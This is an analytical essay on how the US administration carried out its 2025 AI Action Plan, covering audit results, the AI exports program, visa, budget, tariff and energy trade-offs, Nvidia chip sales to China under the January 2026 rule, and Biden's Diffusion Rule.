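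The audit's labels matter more than its total. The audit counted only what public evidence could confirm, so "not publicly verifiable" can cover secret work as well as work that nobody has started. This probably affects the defence and intelligence items most. "Complete" means only that an agency produced the public administrative output the plan asked for, not that the output achieved anything. The audit's statement that a majority of the recommendations had made progress is correct, since 61 of 103 were complete or partly complete, not counting those still in progress, but 54 of the 61 were only partly done. Most of the evidence is guidance, requests for information, calls for funding proposals, task forces and the like.

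| Area | What agencies had issued or begun | What the audit did not find |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Fast-track status for two data-centre projects | Shorter waits for permits |
| Federal land | Four Energy Department sites chosen, and a company picked to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, South Carolina | A finished data centre |
| Electricity grid | About $1.9 billion on offer for better power lines, and an order to six regional grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large users | New transmission capacity or faster connections |
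| Computing for researchers | Access for more than 600 research teams | The federal market in computing time that the plan proposed |
| Government purchasing | A set of tools and negotiated prices for buying AI | Much evidence that agencies buy better |
| DNA screening | No new rule; a 2024 framework still applied | The stronger enforcement that the plan asked for |

The Wilson Center concluded that departments did best on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing something, and less well on those that required construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments. It attributed the weaker results more to the difficulty of building in America than to the administration.

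That is fair for power lines, which take years to build under any president. It is less convincing for DNA screening, where the government already had a framework and mainly needed to strengthen it. The administration did more for workers than for biosecurity. The Labor Department published a guide to AI literacy, opened an apprenticeship website and offered about $50 million for rapid retraining. When Kratsios described the plan to a House committee in January 2026, he reduced it to three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. He left out biosecurity and chip controls. As of August the administration had made no major revision to Biden's controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, although it later issued one, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

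The plan also left out large issues. In *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, Whitford and Dress (2026) judged that the White House had "veered" from the plan in handling security weaknesses in AI. At one point in the preceding year, the government had restricted foreigners' access to an American frontier model.

### The American AI Exports Program

The market-share version should show most clearly in exports. On the day the plan was released, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which set up the American AI Exports Program. The program was meant to have consortia of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. A government could then buy an American AI system without assembling it from a dozen suppliers, and would have less reason to consider a Chinese one.

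By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications for the AI export program, three times what it had expected. David Fogel, a Commerce official, called the competition "a race America has to win", according to the Indian news agency IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials at the same event warned that the Commerce and State departments were short of staff for the work. At the audit's cutoff on 27 August, Commerce had not publicly named any package. The Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, two federal lenders, had prepared to finance deals, but the Wilson Center found no loan tied to a chosen package.

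Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026, almost sixteen months after the order. By then the administration was calling AI "Super Intelligence" and had renamed the programme to match. American commercial diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The companies get faster export-licence reviews, help from officials in dealing with foreign governments, and priority referrals for federal financing. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 groups (IANS, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*). On 30 November Commerce opened a second phase, in which a company can seek support for a single deal without offering the full package.

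This second phase looks sensible, but it weakens the original idea. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme might approve deals that companies would make anyway. They wanted the government to use it as economic statecraft, choosing deals for their benefit to the country. Microsoft and IBM were selling abroad long before the government designated them. If a programme backs whatever its companies already want to sell, the race reading and plain export promotion predict the same decisions.

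The best evidence that it does more would be sales in places where a Chinese supplier was about to win. A week after naming the consortia, Commerce agreed to let Qatar buy chips worth tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The deal is large, but Qatar already wanted American chips and could afford them.

### What the administration would give up

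When the plan was announced, Rubio said that winning the AI race was "non-negotiable" (The White House, *White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan*, 2025). If he meant it, other goals should have given way whenever they conflicted with winning. We can test this by looking at decisions where the race conflicted with something else Trump cared about. There were at least four such conflicts, over immigration, federal spending, tariffs, and wind and solar power. Deregulation can't test it, because the administration wanted less regulation anyway.

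**Foreign researchers.** The H-1B visa lets employers hire foreigners for specialised jobs, many of them in computing. On 19 September 2025, two months after the plan, Trump issued a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 for a new H-1B worker from abroad, up from the usual few thousand dollars in fees. He argued that outsourcing firms were using the visa to replace Americans with cheaper staff. This, he said, discouraged young Americans from technical careers and so endangered the country's lead in science and technology. By that argument, the fee helps the United States in the race, but only after Americans have been trained to fill the jobs, which takes years.

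The government could waive the fee for hires in the national interest, and in October the immigration service explained that it did not apply to people changing status inside the country, which covers many foreign students whom American companies recruit. Where the fee did apply, it would matter little to a laboratory that pays its leading researchers millions of dollars a year. It would be a greater burden on start-ups and universities, which train or employ many of the people whom the large laboratories later hire.

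Judge Leo Sorokin struck down the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas in June 2026, in a case that 20 states had brought (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). In July an appeals court refused to put the ruling on hold (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). According to *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) in Bureaucracy Times, a blog on federal agencies, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a fee of $103,265 through the ordinary process for making regulations. Trump then renewed the blocked order in September. New limits on hiring skilled foreigners came with the renewal, according to Anderson (2026) in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, a commentary on the site of the pro-immigration Cato Institute.

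A government that merely reacted to pressure would probably have dropped the fee after losing twice in court and facing opposition from much of the technology industry. The administration's persistence suggests a settled aim, but that aim is lower immigration. Biden, facing the same rivalry, had instead made attracting skilled foreigners a national security priority. Trump's plan contains nothing on immigration beyond a line about recruiting leading AI researchers to federal agencies.

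**Research budgets.** In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US university research in computing, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. It defended the cut as a way to stop spending on climate, social science and diversity programmes, and proposed keeping funding for AI and quantum research about the same. Kratsios argued that scientific progress depends on spending well, not just spending more.

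The race reading predicts that the government would protect the AI budget. But AI research also draws on mathematics, statistics and engineering, and on graduate students whose grants come from across the NSF. Only weeks later, the plan gave the NSF a leading role in expanding researchers' access to computing, building automated laboratories and setting up places to test AI. Congress rejected most of the cut, and the law Trump signed in January 2026 gave the agency $8.75 billion, about 3% less than before. The enacted budget therefore fits the race reading much better than the president's request does, although members of Congress with a university in their district had their own reasons to oppose the cut.

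**Tariffs on chips.** American data centres run largely on chips made in Taiwan, so a tariff on those chips makes the AI race more expensive for the United States. In August 2025 Trump threatened a tariff of about 100%, with an exemption for companies that build factories in the United States. He argued that a country that cannot make its own advanced chips is vulnerable to events in Asia. This is a serious argument for anyone who expects a long contest with China, because Chinese ships could blockade Taiwan.

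In practice, the administration put the AI race ahead of tariffs on chips. It had exempted chips and servers from its general tariffs in April 2025, and the chip tariff Trump imposed in January 2026 was far narrower than the one he had threatened. It set a rate of 25% on certain advanced processors and exempted those imported for data centres in the United States. The administration gave data centres less relief on other materials. In 2025 it raised tariffs on steel and aluminium to 50% and put the same rate on many copper products, and data centres need a good deal of all three metals.

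**Wind and solar power.** The White House warned in the plan that American AI dominance depended on catching up with China's growth in energy. Solar was the fastest way to add capacity in 2025. The government's Energy Information Administration expected developers to add 63 gigawatts that year, more than half of it solar and about 7% gas. Yet Trump had stopped new federal approvals for wind projects on his first day in office. In July 2025 he signed a law that ended tax credits for wind and solar years early, and the Interior Department began sending routine solar and wind permits to the secretary's office for review. In August the department ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, an offshore project near Rhode Island that was about 80% finished. A judge let construction resume a month later.

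The administration's defence has some force. Data centres need power day and night, and wind and solar output varies with the weather and time of day. The plan calls for "reliable, dispatchable power sources", which operators can turn on when needed, and for keeping old plants open. Trump also correctly pointed out that China dominates the supply of solar equipment, and the plan calls for keeping adversaries' technology out of the energy systems behind AI. None of this explains the halt to Revolution Wind. Stopping a nearly completed wind farm doesn't bring a gas plant into service any sooner, and buyers of large gas turbines were already waiting years for delivery. The Wilson Center's auditors noted that Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, both describe energy as a growing bottleneck. On electricity, then, the administration hindered the United States in the AI race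 by intervening when it could have done nothing.

### Faster permits and the Genesis Mission

Two other measures point the other way. In Executive Order 14318, also signed on the day of the plan's release, Trump told agencies to speed up permits for data centres and the power plants that supply them. The order also told agencies to make federal land available and to use FAST-41, a procedure from a 2015 transport law that puts a project's federal permits on one coordinated timetable. The first data-centre project to qualify was an expansion of a site in Richmond, Virginia, followed by a campus in Ohio. Officials defended the order by arguing that environmental rules made it "almost impossible" to build at the speed required. The burden falls mainly on people who live near the new sites, and in March 2026 the administration asked Congress to address the effects on local communities.

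The Genesis Mission is more ambitious. On 24 November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform. Scientists would use it to train AI models for research, and AI systems would help to design experiments and run them in automated laboratories. He compared the effort with the Manhattan Project and again referred to a race for "global technology dominance". The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. In December it signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, and announced more than $320 million for AI in science. Officials said they hoped to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

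The mission is real support for the race, and an administration that only wanted smaller government would probably not have started it. But it cost little, because the laboratories and most of the computers already existed. The $320 million is about a sixteenth of what the White House had tried to cut from the NSF's budget.

Faster permits are even weaker evidence for the race reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an administration intent on the race had a 90% chance of speeding up permits, and one that just disliked environmental rules had an 85% chance. The permit order would then favour the race reading by only 90 to 85. Suppose also that the first administration had a 5% chance of putting a $100,000 fee on skilled foreign workers, and the second a 20% chance. The fee would then count against the race reading by four to one, enough to outweigh many decisions like the permit order.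 The permit and export orders are also not independent evidence, because Trump issued them together with the plan that called for them.

Biden, who agreed with Trump on little else, had also pressed for faster data-centre permits. A shared concern about China could explain why both presidents did this, but so could the requests both received from the companies building data centres.

### The plan against the four tests

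When goals conflicted, the administration put the AI race ahead of environmental review and usually ahead of tariffs, but behind immigration limits and the president's dislike of wind power. Neither the directionless version of the muddling-through reading nor the race reading predicts this fairly stable order of priorities.

Few of the changes followed news about China. The H-1B fee changed form because judges ruled against it, and Commerce named its export packages after it finished reviewing them. Officials did justify the export programme by citing the risk that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers, which is the trigger the market-share version predicts. But they described an ongoing risk and did not point to specific orders that American companies had lost.

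The size of each policy change depended on who had to agree to it. On its own, the White House made or proposed some very large changes: a visa fee many times the old level, a cut of more than half to the NSF's budget, and a halt to a wind farm in mid-construction. Courts blocked the fee and allowed work on the wind farm to resume, and Congress cut the NSF's budget only slightly. Much of what agencies did under the plan, such as issuing draft standards and requests for information, was small and easy to correct. The overall record therefore looks more like Lindblom's muddling through than the president's own choices do, because other branches of government repeatedly blocked or reduced the changes he sought.

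Agencies cooperated on exports but clashed over power, with the Energy Department seeking more electricity while the Interior Department held up wind and solar projects. Poor coordination does not explain this, because Trump personally signed the orders for data centres and against wind. He also signed the Genesis Mission and the visa fee, and he stood by all four. He was firmly committed to several aims and did not always put beating China first.

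## Selling Nvidia chips to China, 2025 to 2026

Chip sales to China are the best way to test the denial version of the race reading against the market-share version. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling one of its chips to China, let sales resume, asked for a share of the revenue, and then allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip more than six times as powerful.

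### The H20, April to August 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, a chip the company had designed to fit under Biden's limits. Nvidia told investors that officials were worried the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. This is an example of the denial version, since a seller had again found a way to sell chips within the limits and officials restricted it.

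The control was expensive for Nvidia, which had few other customers for a chip designed for China. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington, put the company's reported loss at $5.5 billion. ITIF agreed that the government should keep advanced chips out of China's military systems, but thought blocking a chip designed to comply with American rules went too far. It argued that such controls cut American firms off from the global market and let Chinese competitors take their place.

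On 15 July Nvidia announced that it was applying for H20 licences again and that the government had assured it of approval. AMD soon said the same about the MI308, its own chip for China, on which it had warned of losing up to $800 million. The law firm HSF Kramer linked the change to the framework agreed in US-Chinese trade talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave another reason on television, saying the sales were meant to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He said China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip.

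The H20 did not change between April and July, and officials did not explain why the supercomputer risk had become acceptable. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Neither version of the race reading predicts such a charge, which does nothing to keep chips from China and makes American chips either more expensive for the buyer or less profitable for the seller.

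Few sales followed, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 revenue for the quarter ending in October 2025.

### Trump's announcement of December 2025

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. AMD and Intel would get similar terms. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind the Blackwell chips that American companies were then buying. Blackwell chips remained excluded. Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. All three reasons are commercial, and none refers to a race.

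Other officials reportedly were thinking about the race. A letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted press reports that White House officials had studied Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system and concluded that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips. Officials had reportedly also seen estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If Huawei was about to supply the Chinese market by itself, withholding the H200 would achieve little.

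The comparison of systems makes Huawei look stronger than it is. Huawei got that performance by linking 384 chips, more than five times the 72 Nvidia used, so the argument depends heavily on how many chips Huawei can make.

### How the January 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a regulation on 13 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence for every sale. BIS used to presume that it would refuse an application, but it now decides case by case, provided that the chip and the exporter meet a list of conditions.

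**The performance ceiling.** A chip qualifies if its processing score, the measure BIS introduced in 2022, is below 21,000 and it exchanges data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory speed matters because a fast processor sits idle while it waits for data. The score limit is more than four times the 4,800 that BIS set in 2022 and about thirteen times the 1,600 at which its 2023 controls on dense chips began. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. Blackwell chips such as the B200 exceed both limits.

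BIS caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. It measures this in total processing performance, from the chip's launch to the date of the application. For a single model, this is the same as counting chips, so the company may send one to China for every two sold in the United States since launch.

The cap also rules out Nvidia's old method of designing a chip especially for China, because a chip with no American sales has a cap of zero. In any case, BIS limited the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule.

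The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that chip factories will not divert capacity from American customers to make the chips for China.

The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no prohibited party will get remote access to them. It must also describe how the Chinese buyer screens its customers and secures the site, and list any remote users based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips may not share the weights of models trained on them with anyone not disclosed in the application.

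The testing condition requires an independent American laboratory to check a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips match the application. This also helps the government collect its 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and now have to enter the United States for testing, so the government can tax them as imports. On 14 January Trump put a 25% tariff on imports of the H200 and MI325X. This was the narrow chip tariff that exempted data centres in the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains how the rule and the tariff together are in effect an export fee.

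BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want the chips for data centres outside China. It did not ask for comments, although it had done so for the 2022 controls.

The conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Any US lead, however small, meets this 2026 standard, whereas in 2022 Sullivan had wanted as large a lead as possible.

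### What a million chips would have meant

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, estimated the policy's effect in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Analysts estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, so a cap of half that number would allow China 1 million. McGuire calculated that a million H200s would raise the AI computing power China installed in 2026 by 250% over what it would install with Chinese chips alone.

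If a million H200s are 250% of what China would otherwise install, Chinese production is equivalent to 400,000 H200s. CNAS reached nearly the same number, 390,000, by averaging two forecasts of Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, while Bloomberg expected 600,000, plus 100,000 of a newer model, the 910D.

The forecasts behind the average differ widely. CNAS's figures imply that a 910C is worth about three quarters of an H200, so the low forecast equals about 230,000 H200s and the high one about 550,000. A million H200s would then add about 440% on the low forecast and 180% on the high one. These are all very large increases, but the increase would have been well under 100% if Huawei had made the few million chips that the White House reportedly expected.

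CNAS calculated a slightly lower cap than McGuire. It treated 2 million as Nvidia's total sales of the H200 and assumed that 85% had gone to American users, which gives 1.7 million chips in the United States and a cap of 850,000 for China. Including AMD's chips raised the cap to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s.

Both calculations also assume that BIS would approve sales up to the cap, that Nvidia would make the chips, and that Chinese companies would buy, import and install all of them within the year. The 250% refers to computing power added during 2026, so the rise in China's total stock would be smaller. Both estimates could also be too low, because the older H100 qualifies as well. McGuire thought another million H100s might follow, and CNAS put the maximum for all eligible chips at 2.3 million H200-equivalents.

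### Approved chips and delivered chips

BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications as of 11 May 2026, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That is almost as many as CNAS had calculated the cap would permit. The companies had requested 3.4 million, over three times CNAS's figure, so BIS could not have approved most of the request without breaking its own rule. The cap may therefore explain some of the refusals that look like restraint or haggling.

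According to figures that EconoTimes took from the records, Nvidia got permission to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. AMD got permission to sell 75,000 each to the ride-hailing company DiDi, the video company Kuaishou, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. Officials who weighed each buyer's military ties and security would be unlikely to reach the same number seven times. It looks more like each supplier was given a fixed allowance per customer.

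AMD's four approvals add up to 300,000 chips. That leaves 579,868 for Nvidia, well below CNAS's estimate of 850,000, but AMD's share is harder to reconcile with the cap. CNAS estimated that AMD's worldwide sales of the MI325X were equivalent to only about 97,000 H200s. On the same assumptions as before, AMD's cap would be about 41,000 H200-equivalents, so BIS approved more than seven times the cap even if an MI325X counts as no more than one H200. AMD may have sold far more chips at home than CNAS thought. Or BIS may have approved more than AMD could lawfully ship, because the cap applies to exports and not to licences. CNAS had warned in January that the rule was more a statement of current policy than a hard constraint, since the administration could always approve exports above the threshold.

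Deliveries were much smaller and came much later. On 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold a single H200 to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called the purchases a sovereign decision for China (Miller, *US Approves Chinese Companies for Nvidia H200 Chips*, 2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

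American licensing accounts for part of the delay. Nvidia said the process took more than half a year and came with strict conditions. Beijing was the larger obstacle, though it never announced a ban. CNAS reported in January that Chinese customs officers had told shipping agents that H200s could not enter, and that officials had told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary" and discussed exceptions for universities and research. China had restricted fertiliser exports in the same informal way in 2021. The informal limits let Beijing tighten or relax them from week to week, keep something to bargain with before Trump's next meeting with Xi Jinping, and leave customers uncertain enough to go on ordering from Huawei.

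In August Beijing began to allow imports of H200s, licensing them case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. But under the American rule, BIS would by default refuse to license chips for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, which left the two companies few places to put them. The obvious exception was Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland but is treated as part of China under American export law.

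Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China peaked immediately afterwards, at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" them and had left them out of its forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia was by then under investigation over chips that may have reached China through a company in Singapore. BIS had not withdrawn the approvals, and on 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

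At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, roughly one in seven of the Nvidia chips that BIS had approved. Against McGuire's baseline of 400,000, they would raise the computing power China installed in 2026 by about 20%, rather than the 250% he estimated. His estimate holds up well as a calculation of what Washington was willing to allow, but Beijing and Nvidia then brought the actual number down.

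### Whether sales keep China dependent

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the main strategic argument for selling. He argued that if the United States sells China no chips, Chinese companies have to buy from Huawei, which can use the income from a large protected home market to improve its chips and compete with Nvidia abroad. If Chinese companies can buy somewhat outdated American chips instead, Huawei loses that income, and Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's systems, which makes it costly to switch later. Kessler made the same argument when BIS published the rule, saying that sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)).

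McGuire replied that Huawei could not make enough chips for this to work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, he pointed out that the H200 was better than anything Huawei planned to produce for at least two years. Huawei's chips for 2026 would be slower than its best existing ones, according to its published schedule. Huawei's total output of computing power was a small fraction of Nvidia's, and the gap was growing.

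Who is right depends on what limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei is short of customers, every H200 sold in China can take an order away from it. If it is short of chips, it will sell all it can make whether or not Nvidia is in the market, and each H200 adds to China's computing power. The forecasts that CNAS averaged point to a shortage of chips, at least for 2026. SemiAnalysis based its lower figure on Huawei running out of high-bandwidth memory, the component Biden's officials restricted in December 2024.

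McGuire also thought that sales could backfire even if the goal was market share. Chinese companies with plenty of H200s would need fewer Huawei chips at home and could put the rest into data centres in other countries, where they would compete with American cloud providers. China had hardly done this so far because it had no chips to spare.

Sacks's argument is stronger over a longer period. A company short of chips today may not be in 2029, and customers who have spent three years writing software for Huawei's chips will be harder to win back. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubted that sales would keep China dependent on American chips for long. She argued that Beijing buys foreign technology to learn from it and then do without it. She also argued that by imposing controls and then lifting them, Washington had given China a reason to become self-sufficient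 and taught it that the United States backs down under pressure.

Beijing's behaviour partly supports both of them. Chinese officials would have had little reason to restrict H200 imports if the sales posed no threat to Huawei, so the restrictions suggest that Sacks was right about the effect on Huawei. But the strategy works only if China lets itself become dependent on American chips, and Beijing would not. By the day BIS released the rule, Sacks himself was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) lists that remark under a headline about China outfoxing the American strategy. The administration published the rule anyway and approved most of the licences after that.

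### The charge of incoherence

McGuire called the rule "strategically incoherent". He argued that BIS had accepted that selling advanced chips to China was dangerous, and then created a way to do it. In his view, the conditions would protect nobody unless officials enforced them strictly, which would block nearly every sale.

The supply certificate is his best example. Nvidia had to certify that making H200s for China would not delay any American order, at a time when almost every part of an AI chip was scarce. CNAS quoted the head of TSMC, which makes the chips, saying that the company's advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which supplied roughly 60% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, had sold out through 2026. The H200 and Blackwell chips come off the same production lines, so it is hard to see how Nvidia could make extra H200s for China without affecting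 American customers.

Exporters would have similar trouble vouching for their customers. The most likely buyers were large cloud companies such as Tencent. An exporter would have to rely on them to keep the Chinese military from using their machines, although Chinese law obliges companies to assist the security services. A front company can also get past the screening. CNAS noted that Huawei had probably used a firm called Sophgo to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records, it said that Nvidia's applications included possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries.

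BIS took the loose approach, approving exports of hundreds of thousands of chips during the shortage. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. McGuire had roughly predicted this, but he wrongly expected that nothing would then hold sales back, because he had not accounted for Beijing.

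His charge depends on what the rule was for. McGuire thinks the United States should sell China no AI chips at all, and by that standard any conditional sale is incoherent. For someone who wants market share without giving up the lead, a ceiling and a cap are the obvious tools. CNAS, which opposed the sales, conceded that the American lead would still widen if domestic computing power kept tripling every year while exports to China stayed fixed. American purchases of the H200 had already levelled off, so the cap would rise very little unless officials applied the formula to newer chips, which was McGuire's larger fear. A cap set at half of American sales of the GB300, a Blackwell product, could allow China 2.5 million in 2027 and increase what it installed that year by more than 1,000%.

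The rule would have troubled Lindblom less than it troubled McGuire, because its conditions look like the terms of a bargain. Nvidia got access to China, American chip buyers got priority on supply, the Treasury got 25%, and officials worried about the military got certificates and testing. Some of the wording came from the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have put American buyers first. A policy that gives something to everyone may still fail to achieve any of its purposes. The certificates were probably the weakest part of the deal, because BIS has few means of checking them.

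### Evidence against each version

| Decision | Denial version | Market-share version |
|---|---|---|
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | Fits | Counts against it |
| H20 sales allowed again, July 2025 | Counts against it | Fits |
| 15% revenue share, August 2025 | Counts against it, since the sales go ahead | Counts against it slightly, as a charge on American chips |
| H200 sales announced, December 2025 | Counts strongly against it | Fits |
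| January 2026 rule: ceiling of 21,000 | Counts strongly against it, though Blackwell stays barred | Fits, except for barring Blackwell |
| January 2026 rule: cap, home supply first, 25% tariff | The cap fits; the tariff does not bear on it | Counts against it |
| 879,868 chips approved by May 2026 | Counts strongly against it | Fits |
| Nvidia's halt, November 2026 | No evidence, because the company decided | No evidence about Washington, but a failure for the policy |

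The denial version fits events after April 2025 poorly. It could be consistent with renewed sales of the H20, a weak chip that China had been buying for more than a year, but not with sales of the H200. Michael Horowitz, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, saw the December decision to allow H200 sales as part of a generally softer approach to China and as a win for one side of an argument inside the administration.

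The decision also breaks the AI Action Plan's rule against selling advanced computing to adversaries. BIS used the phrase "advanced computing commodities" in the title of the regulation, so it is hard to argue that the H200 was no longer advanced.

The market-share version correctly predicts the direction of policy from July 2025 onwards, but it is wrong about most of the terms. A government that mainly wanted Chinese companies to choose Nvidia over Huawei would not charge them 25% extra, fill their orders last and limit their purchases to half of what Americans had bought.

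The combined version, selling older chips and withholding the newest, fits better than either alone. It explains why Trump allowed sales of the H200 but not Blackwell, and Lutnick had described a similar policy in July 2025, before the H200 decision. But Lutnick put the limit at the fourth-best chip, and within five months Trump had raised it to the best chip of the previous generation. The combined version also doesn't explain the April 2025 halt. In the summer of 2025, it would have correctly predicted that Blackwell would stay barred, but not how far the limit would rise.

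The eight rows reflect perhaps three independent choices: the halt, the return of the H20 and the opening to the H200. The January rule and the approvals carried out what Trump announced in December, so they aren't separate evidence.

### The chip decisions on the four tests

From July 2025, the administration prioritized selling chips to China over denying them, for all chips below the Blackwell generation. It put American customers ahead of Chinese ones, at least on paper, and took a payment both times it opened the market. Neither version of the race reading includes government revenue as a goal, but Trump asked for it twice and raised the rate, which suggests that he valued it for its own sake.

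*What triggered the changes.* Officials justified the April control by citing the risk of Chinese misuse, as the denial version predicts, and the H200 decision by citing Huawei's progress, as the market-share version predicts. But the second justification relied on an estimate of Huawei's output several times higher than outside forecasts. Reuters instead traced the H200 decision to Trump's summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which is closer to what the directionless version predicts. Officials who behaved as Lindblom describes would have learned from Beijing's rejection of the H20, and the offer of a better chip could be read as a sign that they did. But when Beijing rejected that chip too, Washington kept the policy unchanged for most of a year.

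The steps were large and went in both directions. The administration closed a market worth billions of dollars, reopened it three months later, and then raised the limit on processing scores more than fourfold. Lindblom's version of muddling through fits only the licensing stage, where BIS could approve sales one buyer at a time and stop at any point.

Parts of the government took conflicting positions on the chip sales, and nobody reconciled them. The Justice Department had recently described H200s as "integral to modern military applications", a phrase that the Office of Rep. Meeks quoted to the Commerce Department when Trump opened sales. The Pentagon kept Alibaba and Tencent on its list of military companies while Commerce approved chips for both. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 for a bill to tighten licensing of these chips, despite opposition from within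 the White House (Roll Call (2026)). Trump settled the matter for the executive branch by announcing a decision, and Commerce wrote the rule to match it five weeks later.

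## Chips in other countries, from the Diffusion Rule to the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can train a model on American chips without importing any. It rents time on chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, sends its data and code over the internet, and downloads the finished model. No goods go to China, so the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 did not prevent this. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that data centres could legally supply computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in this way until November 2026.

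### The Diffusion Rule

In their last week in office, Biden's officials tried to narrow this gap by limiting how many chips most countries could import, rather than trying to identify every Chinese customer. They announced these limits, known as the Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025 in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

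The Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, could buy chips without limit, while China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could buy none. About 120 other countries faced caps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, and what a buyer there could import depended on the buyer and the size of the order.

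| Buyer in a capped country | What it could import |
|---|---|
| Anyone with a small order, such as a university or hospital | Up to about 1,700 advanced chips, with no licence and no effect on the country's cap |
| An ordinary company or a government | A share of the country's cap of 50,000 chips, or 100,000 if its government signed a security agreement with the United States |
| A company that met American security standards, based anywhere except a country of concern | Up to 320,000 chips over two years |
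| A company that met the same standards, based in the United States or a close ally | Up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity |

The caps would have worked even if sellers knew little about their customers. A front company in Malaysia might deceive Nvidia about who was renting its machines, but those machines would still count against Malaysia's allowance. But the rule also limited buyers with no connection to China. Renting would have remained possible, because the White House wanted to stop countries of concern from training advanced AI systems but still allow ordinary uses such as banking.

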